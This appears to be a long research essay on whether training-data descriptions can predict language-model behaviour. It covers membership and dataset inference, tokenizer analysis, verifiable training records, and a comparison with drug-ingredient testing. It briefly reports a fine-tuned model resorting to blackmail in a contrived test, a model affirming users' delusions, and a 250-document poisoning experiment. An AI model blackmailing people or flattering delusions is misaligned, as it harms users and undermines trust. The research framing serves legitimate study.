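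*Where do LLM values come from* points out that every behavior has a most influential training example and a least influential one. This makes explanations easier to produce, since some example always ranks first. When Olmo 3 learned to affirm a user's delusions, the top-ranked example favored complying and the bottom-ranked one favored refusing. Attribution found both, but it couldn't show why the model learned to comply rather than refuse.

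The forecasts in the table are forecasts only in a limited sense. The calculations didn't use the results of training, but Dolci and the Olmo 3 models were already public, so the researchers could have known roughly what to expect. None of these teams describes publicly registering a forecast before training, and there seems to be no preregistered or blind forecast of a language model's behavior from its training data. The closest example is an experiment in which Bhalla and colleagues altered the data for 5 percent of prompts so that a model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to test questions. Goodfire reports that the method found the cause, but the same people had altered the data and looked for the cause.

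A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Ai2 could publish its next preference dataset a month before releasing the model, and outsiders could use it to register forecasts of specific behaviors. A second group could make forecasts from only a coarse disclosure, and comparing the two groups' accuracy would show how much the full data adds.

### Whether the findings apply to frontier models

Open-data models are much smaller than the best commercial ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 40 times as many weights as the largest Apertus model. The gap in methods has narrowed more than the gap in size. On a 2025 math competition, OLMo 2's largest model scored 0.9 percent, while Olmo 3.1 Think, whose post-training included long written reasoning and reinforcement learning, scored 78.1 percent. Findings from Olmo 3 are therefore a better guide to commercial models than those from Pythia, which had no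 post-training.

Model size alone may not matter much for forecasts based on preference data, since Goodfire reports similar losses of safety in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The link between what a model knows and how many training documents cover it has held in every model family that researchers have checked, although larger models need fewer documents.

Synthetic data is a bigger obstacle because a model can pick up traits from the teacher model that wrote it. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares Olmo with a version of Google's Gemini fine-tuned only on example answers. Gemini was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and both traits came largely from the teacher that wrote the answers. Replacing the answers to small sets of prompts with a different teacher's answers removed the traits, but dropping those prompts did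 not. Presumably the new answers taught a different behavior, while dropping the prompts let the remaining data determine it. Searching the prompts by subject would not have revealed the teacher's influence.

Open models are probably least informative about how reinforcement learning affects commercial models. Olmo 3's values changed much less at that stage than in fine-tuning on example answers or preference training. *Where do LLM values come from* attributes this to Ai2's rewards, which were based only on answers that a program could check. Commercial developers also reward tone, honesty and conduct during long tasks, and they do far more of this training, mostly on text that isn't in any index of collected documents.

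## Checking a developer's data claims against the model

A forecast based on a description of training data is only as good as the description. Researchers can check Ai2's claims about Olmo 3 by searching its training data, but most developers don't publish theirs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a developer could falsify what it reports. It could also make an honest mistake, for instance if someone had planted documents in a web corpus it used.

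Nobody can inspect a finished language model and list the documents it was trained on, so outsiders have to look for traces of those documents in the model's behavior. These traces can sometimes show that a developer used certain text, but they rarely show that the developer excluded it. Forecasts of hazardous capability often depend on knowing what was excluded.

### Testing for one document

Membership inference is a test of whether one particular document was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes the general form, in which the tester gives each document a score and then applies a threshold. A common version has three steps:

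1. Compute the model's loss on the document. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss is weak evidence that the developer used the document.
2. Subtract the loss of a reference model that did not train on the document.
3. Flag the document if the difference falls below a threshold.

The score is therefore

$$s(x) = L_{\text{model}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

Comparison with a reference model matters because some text is easy to predict whether or not a model has seen it. In an invented example, a standard software license has a loss of 0.8 under both models, while a diary entry has a loss of 3.1 under the tested model and 3.4 under the reference model. The difference between the models suggests that the tested model was trained on the diary entry, even though the license has the lower loss.

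Researchers often use AUC to measure how well a test identifies training documents. AUC is the chance that the test scores a random training document as more likely to be training data than a random document from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a fairly good AUC can still be useless for judging single documents, so a stricter measure is the share of training documents it detects when its threshold lets it wrongly flag only, say, 1 percent of other documents.

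### Early successes that came from dates

Some early tests seemed to work well when researchers compared Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date with articles from after it, which the model could not have seen. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) report that one popular method reached an AUC of about 0.7 on such a collection. They then replaced the older articles with ones that the Pile's makers had held out of training. The model had now seen neither group, so the AUC should have dropped to 0.5, but it was still 0.7. The method had been detecting the difference between older and newer articles.

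Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the problem by comparing the Pile's training and test sets. They tested five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every source except GitHub code, where it reached about 0.72. On the Pile as a whole, the AUC for the largest model was 0.513 with the loss alone and 0.558 with a reference model.

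They suggest two main reasons for these poor results. Developers usually train a model on a huge corpus about once, which leaves little trace of any one document. New documents also repeat a lot of old text. On average, 39 percent of the seven-word sequences in the held-out arXiv papers also occurred in the training data, so it's not clear that these papers were meaningfully new to the model.

### Stronger tests

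Better methods help, but not enough. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models on random halves of a text collection. Each document is then in the training data of about half the models, and comparing their loss on it with the other models' loss shows how much training on it normally changes the loss. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to one billion weights each.

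With 128 reference models per test and one pass over the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model's AUC was only 0.553. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights, but developers rarely train on most of their text that often. Nobody outside a large company could train 128 copies of a commercial model, so outsiders would have to use weaker tests, which would probably do worse.

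In the newest experiment, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated Ai2's 50-billion-token mid-training of an OLMo 2 model with one billion weights. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. For reference, they used Ai2's original run, which had the same data except for the inserted documents. An outsider testing a commercial model would not have such a closely matched reference.

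For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but the test detected only 3.8 percent of them at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998, so more than 99 percent of its flags would be wrong.

Some documents were much easier to detect. With a threshold set separately for each source, the test detected 52 percent of short posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It detected 79 percent of arXiv papers inserted eight times, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. On average, 89 percent of the effect remained after post-training, so a source that a developer repeated many times may be detectable even in a finished product.

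These results depend on the reference model. Without one, the loss gave an AUC of 0.519. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well as Ai2's run. But an outsider could train one only if the developer had published the data, and then it would be easier to search the data.

### Pooling evidence from many documents

Dataset inference tests whether a whole dataset was in the training data by pooling weak signals from many documents. Suppose that training on a document shifts its score by an average of $d$ standard deviations, and the tester has $n$ suspect documents and $m$ comparable documents that the developer can't have used. The evidence is then

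$$z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1/n+1/m}}$$

If $d$ is 0.05 and there are 10,000 documents in each group, $z$ is $0.05/0.0141 \approx 3.5$. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 5,000 tests. With 100 documents in each group, $z$ would be only 0.35, which is easily explained by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.05 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.514, almost exactly what Duan and colleagues found using the loss alone. A signal too weak to be useful for one document can therefore be strong evidence about a large collection.

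Maini and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. An author who suspects that a developer used her book supplies passages from it, along with comparable passages that the developer could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The tester splits both groups in two. On the first half, the tester calculates 52 membership scores for each passage and fits a weighted sum that separates suspect passages, labeled 0, from held-out ones, labeled 1. The tester then applies the same weights to the second half and compares the averages $\mu$ with a t-test:

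$$H_0:\ \mu_{\text{suspect}} \ge \mu_{\text{held-out}} \qquad H_1:\ \mu_{\text{suspect}} < \mu_{\text{held-out}}$$

The tester fits the weights on separate passages to avoid mistaking accidental patterns for a real difference. If the result would be very unlikely under $H_0$, the tester concludes that the developer trained on the book.

On the largest Pythia model, with 1,000 documents per group, the test correctly identified the training data for all 20 parts of the Pile. It gave no false alarms when both groups were held-out text. The threshold of $p<0.1$ is lenient, since it allows a false alarm in one test out of ten, but many of the p-values were far smaller.

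A good reference model greatly reduces the number of documents needed to detect that a collection was in the training data. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detection when they used Ai2's run as the reference, and 87 when they used a public checkpoint from before mid-training.

These tests use the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) avoids the need for them by fine-tuning the model on part of the dataset and measuring how much its answers to the rest change. The change is larger if the model had already been trained on the dataset. The method requires the developer to let customers fine-tune the model.

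### Finding comparable text

Pooling also magnifies differences that have nothing to do with training. If the held-out documents are 0.05 standard deviations harder to predict because they are rough drafts, $z$ is again 3.5, and the developer appears to have trained on the disputed documents even if it didn't. Adding more documents increases $z$ further, which makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

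Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had been trained on, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. The documents they had inserted were mostly arXiv papers, which had made the model better at arXiv papers in general. This general improvement was larger than the extra improvement from training on a particular paper.

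Good comparison text is hard to find. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) used several methods, including dataset inference, to check whether developers had trained on benchmark questions, and just over 60 percent of the results were correct. Dataset inference worked in a controlled setting but was unreliable on real benchmarks, whose published training and test portions may not be comparable.

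*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial solution. Some documents contain random-looking strings with a fixed format, such as cryptographic hashes, and anyone can generate more strings of the same kind. The researchers generated 127 new strings for each real one and used them as the held-out text. The method seems sound, but it works only for datasets with enough such strings.

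### Whether a test can prove anything

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection, that an accuser needs to know the test's false-alarm rate but cannot measure it. This rate is the chance that the test would flag the text if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it would mean retraining the model without the text, which no outsider can do for a commercial model.

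Even perfectly matched drafts don't prevent false positives. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data included reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages about him. The test result would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

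This is a serious problem in court, the setting Zhang and colleagues have in mind, and also when checking a developer's claim that it removed data. If a developer truthfully reports that it removed a set of virology papers, web pages that discuss those papers could still make the report look false. The problem matters less for forecasting what a model knows, because the model can learn many of the book's facts from reviews and summaries.

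Zhang and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence. A publisher can choose a random string from a list of $N$, hide it in a web page and keep the list. After the model's release, the publisher ranks all $N$ strings by the model's loss. If the developer did not train on the page, the hidden string is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it comes among the first $k$ is

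$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

With 1,000 possible strings, the hidden one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first by luck. This bound holds for any model, even one whose training is secret. But the publisher has to insert the string before the developer collects the page, and a program that cleans web text might delete it.

Verbatim extraction means getting a model to reproduce a long passage from its training data word for word. The New York Times used this kind of evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. If an accuser tries $P$ short prompts and each has $U$ plausible, equally likely continuations, the chance of getting the exact passage by luck is at most about $P/U$. With 100 prompts and a billion possible continuations, the chance is at most about one in ten million. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, but several sentences of ordinary prose surely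 have enough of them to make a lucky match very unlikely.

Extraction finds only text that the model has memorized. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 documents that their membership test ranked highest, 713 of which were in the training data. A 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest of these would have required about 230,000 attempts. Developers can also train models to avoid reproducing text, as the Apertus team did, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that a document was absent from the training data. A successful extraction shows that the text was in the training data, but not where the developer got it. A newspaper article, for example, may have come from a copy on another site.

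### Evidence from the tokenizer

The tokenizer reveals some of the proportions that the EU template lets developers withhold. Most developers build the tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, merges the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a sample of text into one token, and repeats this thousands of times. Even developers of closed models often publish the resulting list of merges, because customers need the tokenizer to estimate their costs.

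Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of the merges to work out what was in the sample. If the program merged pair $m$ at some step, then $m$ must have been at least as frequent as every other pair $p$ at that point:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,c_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\,c_{i,p}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of category $i$, and $c_{i,m}$ is how often the pair occurs in a fixed amount of text from that category.

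Suppose a tokenizer was trained on a sample of English and code, with English making up a share $\alpha$. With invented numbers, one pair of tokens occurs 30 times per page in English and 5 times in code, while another occurs 10 times in English and 25 times in code. Training merges the most frequent pair first, so if it merged the second pair before the first, then $10\alpha+25(1-\alpha) \ge 30\alpha+5(1-\alpha)$, and $\alpha$ was at most one half. Each later merge adds more limits of this kind, and a computer finds the shares that violate them least.

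In tests on tokenizers with known training data, the method's typical error was about 0.01 percentage points for a mixture of 112 languages and just over one point for five broad domains, such as books and code. The method estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on a sample that was 99 percent English, GPT-3.5's on one that was 63 percent code, and GPT-4o's on one that was 39 percent in languages other than English. A reader could apply it to a newer tokenizer to put rough numbers on a phrase like OpenAI's "substantial representation across EU official languages".

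The main weakness is that these are shares of the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's own training data. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges can't be used to infer anything about Meta's data. Estimates for real models are also likely to be less accurate than the controlled tests suggest. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) finds that language shares are easier to estimate than domain shares, because two corpora with the same domain label can contain quite different text. This makes the estimates less useful for forecasting hazardous capability, which requires shares by subject.

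### Records that a verifier can check

A developer that wants people to believe its description can cooperate with a verifier. Choi and colleagues define proof of training data as a protocol by which a developer convinces a third party that particular data produced a particular set of weights. In their version, the developer commits to a random seed before training, saves checkpoints during training, and later gives the verifier the checkpoints, the data, and the code.

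The verifier reruns the training between a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints and compares the results with the recorded weights. Rerunning all of the training would take too much compute, so the verifier uses a lighter test on the other segments. Models briefly fit the text they have just trained on better than other text, so if the record is accurate, the loss on each batch of data should drop most at the checkpoint right after it. The procedure can use as little as 1.3 percent of the original training compute.

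The chance of catching a developer's false claims by rerunning segments of its training depends on how much of the record is false. If the developer faked 1 percent of the segments and the verifier reran 20 at random, the chance of picking a false one would be $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 300 reruns. Choi and colleagues accept that a check using a practical amount of computation will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, so it would not find 250 planted documents that the developer had omitted from its record.

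Developers could also forge their training records. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that in proof of learning, an earlier scheme that used similar records, cheaters could produce logs that passed the check with less computation than honest training requires. Choi and colleagues designed defenses against the known attacks but don't claim that their protocol is provably secure.

Hidden extra data is especially hard to rule out. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes, a developer could train on private data first and then on the data it declares. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report that tests based on memorization are poor at detecting added data. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, links the fingerprints so that nobody can alter one later, and replays a random selection of updates. A verifier can then check whether a particular sample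 was in the training data. The system slowed training by at most 19 percent on a model with two billion weights.

If this works at larger scales, it would be the first practical way to verify that a developer had excluded particular data. But the system identifies data by its exact text, so a reworded copy of an excluded paper would presumably go undetected. It also has to run during training, so it can't check models that have already been trained.

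Cryptography could in principle be even more useful for forecasting a model's behavior. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights, and auditors can later request calculations on them. An auditor could ask how many documents mention a given pathogen and get a provably correct number without reading any of them. However, *ZKPROV* (2025) reports that such proofs of training generally require too much computation for large language models.

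*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a much less resource-intensive approach, in which the developer signs its claims about data and attaches them to the exact model file. This shows who made a claim and which model it concerns, but the claim could still be false.

### Which claims can be checked

Without the developer's cooperation, an outsider learns very little from a negative result. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a document was in the training data, and applies the test from the OLMo 2 experiment, which catches 3.8 percent of training documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of others. If the test doesn't flag the document, the probability falls only to about 49 percent.

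Proportions are also hard to determine with dataset inference. A weak signal could mean that the developer used only a small part of a dataset, or that it used the whole dataset early in training and the traces faded.

Claims about filtering are even harder to check. An outsider can test a model on virology, but a low score may reflect refusal training rather than filtering. The table applies the methods to the fields of the EU template.

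| Field | What an outsider can check | What an inspector with the data could check |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Very little | The number of tokens |
| Languages | Rough shares, from the tokenizer | The exact share of each language |
| Latest collection date | Whether the model knows of later events without searching | The dates of the documents |
| Named public datasets | Whether the developer used them, given comparable held-out text | How much of each it used, and how often |
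| Licensed and other private data | Only passages that the model reproduces | The files and contracts |
| Scraped websites | Pages where the owner hid a random string in time | The amount of text from each site |
| User data | Almost nothing | Whether conversations from users who opted out are present |
| Synthetic data | Perhaps habits shared with the model named as its source | The records of which model wrote what |
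| Removal of illegal content | Almost nothing | How much a filter missed, in a sample |

Outsiders can best check the languages, the date and the named datasets, which mainly support broad predictions about what a model knows. Checking the other claims would require access to the data. That access could go to the AI Office, which can already fine developers over their summaries, or to a technical body such as AISI.

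An inspector could measure proportions by reading a small random sample. If 2 percent of 10,000 sampled documents dealt with virology, the true share would very likely be within 0.3 points of that. Proving that something is absent is difficult, even with full access to the data. If none of the 10,000 documents dealt with a dangerous technique, the inspector could be 95 percent confident only that the share was below about 0.03 percent. That share could still amount to three million documents in a corpus the size of Ai2's Dolma pool, so the inspector would also have to search the whole corpus for specific terms.

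The inspector would then need some assurance that the files were the ones the developer had trained on, which requires a verifiable training record. Developers would worry about leaks, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The inspector would learn the result without seeing the data or the weights.

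## Raw materials and supplier checks in drug manufacturing

Drug makers buy many of their ingredients from other companies. Each delivery comes with a document describing it, but US rules require the drug maker to do some testing of its own before using the material. These checks have still failed several times, with fatal results, and the failures can help us judge how far to rely on a developer's description of its training data.

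### From delivery to production

The main US rule is section 211.84 of the federal drug regulations, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*. Together with the sections just before it in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, it requires a maker to follow written procedures and handle each delivery in roughly this order:

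1. Look for wrong labels, damaged containers, broken seals and contamination, and give each lot in the shipment its own code.
2. Keep the lot in quarantine so that nobody uses it too early.
3. Take samples. The number of containers to open depends on how much the material varies, how precise the result must be and how reliable the supplier has been.
4. Run at least one identity test, which confirms that the material is what the label says.
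5. Compare the material with a written specification, a list of tests and limits for purity, strength and quality.
6. Release the lot for production or reject it.

For the fifth step, the maker may rely on the supplier's test results, usually called a certificate of analysis, but it must do the identity test itself and check from time to time that the supplier's results are reliable.

ICH Q7, an international guideline also published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives makers of active ingredients more specific advice. It recommends buying from approved suppliers against an agreed specification and knowing who originally made any critical material. A maker should fully analyze at least three batches from a supplier before reducing its own testing, then repeat a full analysis at intervals and compare the results with the supplier's certificates of analysis.

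Three good batches are limited evidence that a supplier is reliable. If one in ten of the supplier's batches were bad, all three would still pass about 73 percent of the time ($0.9^3$). The identity test on every batch therefore matters even after a supplier has passed.

The rule on testing has not changed since 2008, and the FDA's text of Q7 dates from 2016. Recent changes mostly concern identifying manufacturers. In July 2026 the FDA proposed clearer registration rules for foreign plants that make drug components only for other foreign plants. Some of these plants may not be registered now. The FDA has also proposed requiring labels to name the original manufacturer of each active ingredient. In Europe, EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) began a revision of the EU's guidance on qualification and validation.

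### Heparin, 2007 and 2008

Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals use it in dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from the lining of pig intestines. In January 2008, health officials in Missouri told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about sudden reactions among children on dialysis at one hospital. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom et al., 2008) reports 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states from November 2007 through January 2008. Patients often had low blood pressure, nausea and shortness of breath within half an hour of a dose.

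The reactions were strongly associated with heparin sold by Baxter, which bought the drug's active ingredient from a company with a plant in Changzhou, China. Baxter began a recall in January and widened it in February. The FDA received reports of 81 patients who had been given heparin and died after allergic symptoms or low blood pressure, but it could not establish that heparin caused every death.

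The adulterant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a joint supplement made from animal cartilage. Someone had chemically added extra sulfate groups, which made it resemble heparin. Investigators suspected fraud because the modified substance was much cheaper than heparin and does not occur naturally in pig intestine. Kishimoto and colleagues (2008) found that it activates a system in human blood that releases bradykinin. Bradykinin widens blood vessels, which explains the falls in blood pressure.

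The standard tests passed the adulterated heparin because they measured the wrong thing. The official potency test measured how well a sample kept sheep plasma from clotting, and the adulterant also slows clotting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pure heparin has 180 units of activity per milligram, the adulterant has 40, and the specification requires at least 140. A mixture with 25 percent adulterant would have

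$$0.75\times 180 + 0.25\times 40 = 145$$

units and would pass. The same amount of an inactive filler would have brought it down to 135, and the test would have caught it.

Two other methods found the adulterant. Nuclear magnetic resonance puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and records signals from its hydrogen atoms, and the adulterant gave a signal where pure heparin gives none. Capillary electrophoresis pulls molecules through a thin tube with an electric field, and the adulterant moved at a different speed from heparin. The FDA published both methods in March 2008, and in June the US Pharmacopeia added them to its official specification for heparin. In 2009 it replaced the sheep plasma test with one that uses purified clotting factors, in which the adulterant has little effect.

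A better audit might have helped too. The FDA approved the Changzhou plant as a source without inspecting it, because the agency had confused it with another plant with a similar name. But an auditor who checked only that the plant ran the official tests correctly would have found nothing wrong.

### Diethylene glycol

Diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent that can cause fatal kidney failure, can contaminate glycerin and similar syrupy ingredients of liquid medicines. FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023) lists poisonings going back to 1937, when 107 people in the United States died. The solvent was part of that drug's formula, but most of the later poisonings involved contaminated ingredients from suppliers. In Haiti, at least 80 people died in 1995 and 1996 after taking a syrup made with contaminated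 glycerin.

In the glycerin cases, the medicine makers skipped full identity testing and relied on the supplier's certificate. Often that certificate was a copy on a distributor's letterhead that didn't show who had made the glycerin or how many times it had changed hands. In 2022 and 2023, contaminated medicines in at least seven countries were associated with more than 300 deaths, mostly of children under five, and manufacturers had again relied on certificates. USP, which sets the official specifications, gives much the same causes.

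Unlike the heparin adulterant, diethylene glycol was detectable with a known test. The official identity test for glycerin has several parts. The first uses infrared light to confirm that glycerin is present, but it is not suitable for detecting diethylene glycol. The second uses gas chromatography, which separates the components of a sample, and can measure diethylene glycol down to the limit of 0.10 percent. A maker that ran only the first part could truthfully say it had confirmed that glycerin was present, without having checked for diethylene glycol.

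The FDA also recommends testing every container of these ingredients, because it has seen contamination vary widely from one container to the next. If one drum in a delivery of 50 is contaminated, a maker that opens eight at random has only a 16 percent chance of opening the bad one.

The poisonings have continued. In October 2025 the World Health Organization issued an alert about cough syrups from India, where at least 20 children had died, according to a BBC report cited in *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India* (Eglovitch, 2025). A few days earlier, the WHO had no official information about the source of the contamination, according to *WHO warns of ‘regulatory gap’ as toxic cough syrups kill 21 children* (South First, 2025), so we can't assume that a skipped identity test was again to blame. In *DEG deaths*, Nagarajan (2025) sees gaps in regulation from the factory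 to the pharmacist, despite official promises of higher standards and regular inspections.

### Nitrosamines

Nitrosamines are a family of chemicals, some of which probably cause cancer. In June 2018 the FDA learned that valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, contained one called NDMA, and recalls followed. According to the FDA's *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024), regulators later found nitrosamines in drugs for heartburn, diabetes and tuberculosis. Routine tests for purity, identity and known impurities are unlikely to detect them, so a supplier's certificate could be a complete and accurate record of those tests and still not list them.

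Nitrosamines can form when amines, which are common in drugs and solvents, react with nitrites under acidic conditions. Many inactive ingredients contain nitrites at a few parts per million, so an active ingredient and a filler can each meet their specifications and still produce a carcinogen together. In some drugs, the amount of nitrosamines also rises during storage.

Some manufacturers' drugs contained nitrosamines even though their own process was not prone to forming them, because they used solvents that a contractor had recovered from other companies' production. The FDA now recommends asking suppliers whether a material is recovered, assessing each product for nitrosamine risk, and testing those at risk. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that in April the agency warned makers of combination products about possible nitrosamines.

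### Counterparts in training data

*FactSheets* (2018) proposes that companies selling AI services publish a document modeled on a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. The company would list the training datasets, describe any quality checks and attach a datasheet for each dataset if one exists. The document resembles a certificate of analysis that the buyer accepts without an identity test, since all the information in it comes from the supplier.

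Because developers often get data from sources they can't fully trust, *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) recommends thorough documentation along the whole supply chain, with cryptographic protection so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. Like the seal on a drum of raw materials, this protects the contents but doesn't guarantee that they were good when sealed.

The detailed comparison with drug ingredients in the table below is original and does not come from these works.

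| Drug manufacturing | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of analysis | Datasheet or data card | A certificate reports measurements of one lot, while a datasheet mostly records how people made the dataset |
| Identity test | Dataset inference | A drug maker tests the material before using it, while dataset inference looks for traces in the finished model |
| Specification | Filtering rules | A specification sets limits that the material must meet, while a filtering rule only determines what to remove |
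| Supplier audit | Audit of a data vendor | No established standard tells a data auditor what to look for |
| Lot code and quarantine | A fixed, fingerprinted version of a dataset, held back until someone has checked it | Web pages can change after someone has listed them |

The analogy between identity tests and dataset inference is the weakest. An outsider using dataset inference is more like a patient trying to work out from a tablet which factory supplied the powder. The developer is in the drug maker's position and could open the files it bought and compare them with the vendor's description.

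The row on lot codes points to a weakness of web data, which can change after it is documented. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes data users, who train models on a collection, from data aggregators, who define the collection but don't necessarily store it. A large image dataset, for instance, may be only a list of web addresses. If a page changes between the day an aggregator lists it and the day a developer downloads it, the documentation describes a different lot from the one the developer received.

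Synthetic data is fairly similar to recovered solvents. It can carry traits from the model that wrote it into an otherwise unrelated model. The FDA wants drug makers to ask about recovered materials, and a developer could likewise ask its vendors whether a model produced any of their text.

### Where the analogy fails

A drug specification is useful for prediction because someone has connected the measured property to an effect. The limit for NDMA is an example. In rats, a daily dose of 0.0959 milligrams per kilogram of body weight causes tumors in half the animals. The FDA divides this by 50,000 to get from a risk of one in two to a risk of one in 100,000, and multiplies by a body weight of 50 kilograms:

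$$\frac{0.0959\times 50}{50{,}000}\approx 0.000096\ \text{mg a day}$$

This is about 96 nanograms. For a drug with a maximum dose of 320 milligrams a day, the limit is $96/320 = 0.3$ parts per million. If a laboratory measures 0.6 parts per million, the lifetime risk by the same formula is about two in 100,000.

The calculation is rough because it assumes that risk falls in a straight line from the far higher doses tested in rats to the doses people take, and that patients take the drug every day for 70 years. But anyone with the measurement can make the same forecast and knows which assumptions went into it. A few similar relations exist for training data. For example, the number of documents that state a fact helps predict how likely a model is to answer questions about it correctly. There is no comparable formula for predicting from the amount of flattery in a dataset whether a model will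 flatter its users.

Limits set as a share of the total can also fail for training data. The 250 planted documents in the poisoning experiment made up about 1.6 parts per million of the largest model's training text, so a limit of one part per million would have excluded them. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the same documents would make up about 0.07 parts per million, well below the limit, but they might be just as effective. This kind of limit works for NDMA because the patient's daily dose of the drug is fixed.

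Interactions are a risk with both drug materials and training data. Chemists understand the reaction that forms nitrosamines and can predict which combinations are at risk. But researchers discovered the effects of insecure code and of number lists generated by a teacher model only by training models on them, and they can't yet list the risky combinations.

Drug makers and AI developers also differ on mixing. ICH Q7 says that makers should not blend a batch that fails its specification with good batches to bring the average within limits. AI developers dilute doubtful material all the time, because imperfect quality filters always leave some in a large corpus. Dilution may be harmless for most text, but it can hide a problem without removing it, as it did with insecure code, so a test of the average may be misleading.

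There is also no agreed specification for acceptable training data, whereas glycerin has one official limit for diethylene glycol. The phrase "filtered for safety", for example, has no official meaning. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) notes that the EU's AI Act calls for datasets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, but that it is often unclear what these requirements mean in practice.

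### The case for checking anyway

These differences weaken the analogy as an argument that data descriptions predict behavior, but they weaken the argument for checking the descriptions much less. Drug makers test deliveries because suppliers' documents have sometimes been wrong about simple facts, such as what was in the drum and where it came from. Checking such facts doesn't require a theory of how the ingredient affects the body.

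After the glycerin poisonings, the FDA recommended more complete certificates that name the original manufacturer, but it also told drug makers to test the glycerin themselves. The EU's template for training data so far covers only documentation. Adding more fields to it would provide more detail, as a longer certificate from a glycerin dealer would, but not an independent test.

A verified record can also become more informative later, when researchers learn what to look for. Before 2018, few people would have cared which contractor had recovered a drug maker's solvent. Once the FDA understood how nitrosamines form, records of the contractor helped show which drugs needed testing. If researchers discovered that a model passes on a dangerous trait to models trained on its text, a developer with a reliable list of the models behind its synthetic data could tell at once which of its products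 to retest. Outsiders could do the same if the list were public.

One objection to verification is that it can create false confidence. The heparin passed real tests, which probably reassured people who should have been worried. Similarly, a verified statement that a corpus contains no virology papers could mislead someone who took it to mean that the model can't answer questions about virology. That risk is a reason to report exactly what an inspector checked, and to change the check when someone finds a way around it, as the US Pharmacopeia did.

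A more practical objection is that checking every source would cost too much, since drug makers test a limited number of ingredients and a corpus may draw on millions of websites. ICH Q7 allows less testing for suppliers with a good record. A developer could similarly focus its checks on the datasets it buys or generates for post-training, which are smaller and often matter more for behavior.

Someone outside the company also needs to enforce the checks. According to the FDA, inspectors can review drug makers' reports on how they qualified their vendors, although the reports aren't public. The AI Office could ask developers for similar reports on their data vendors, including which samples they tested and which deliveries they rejected.
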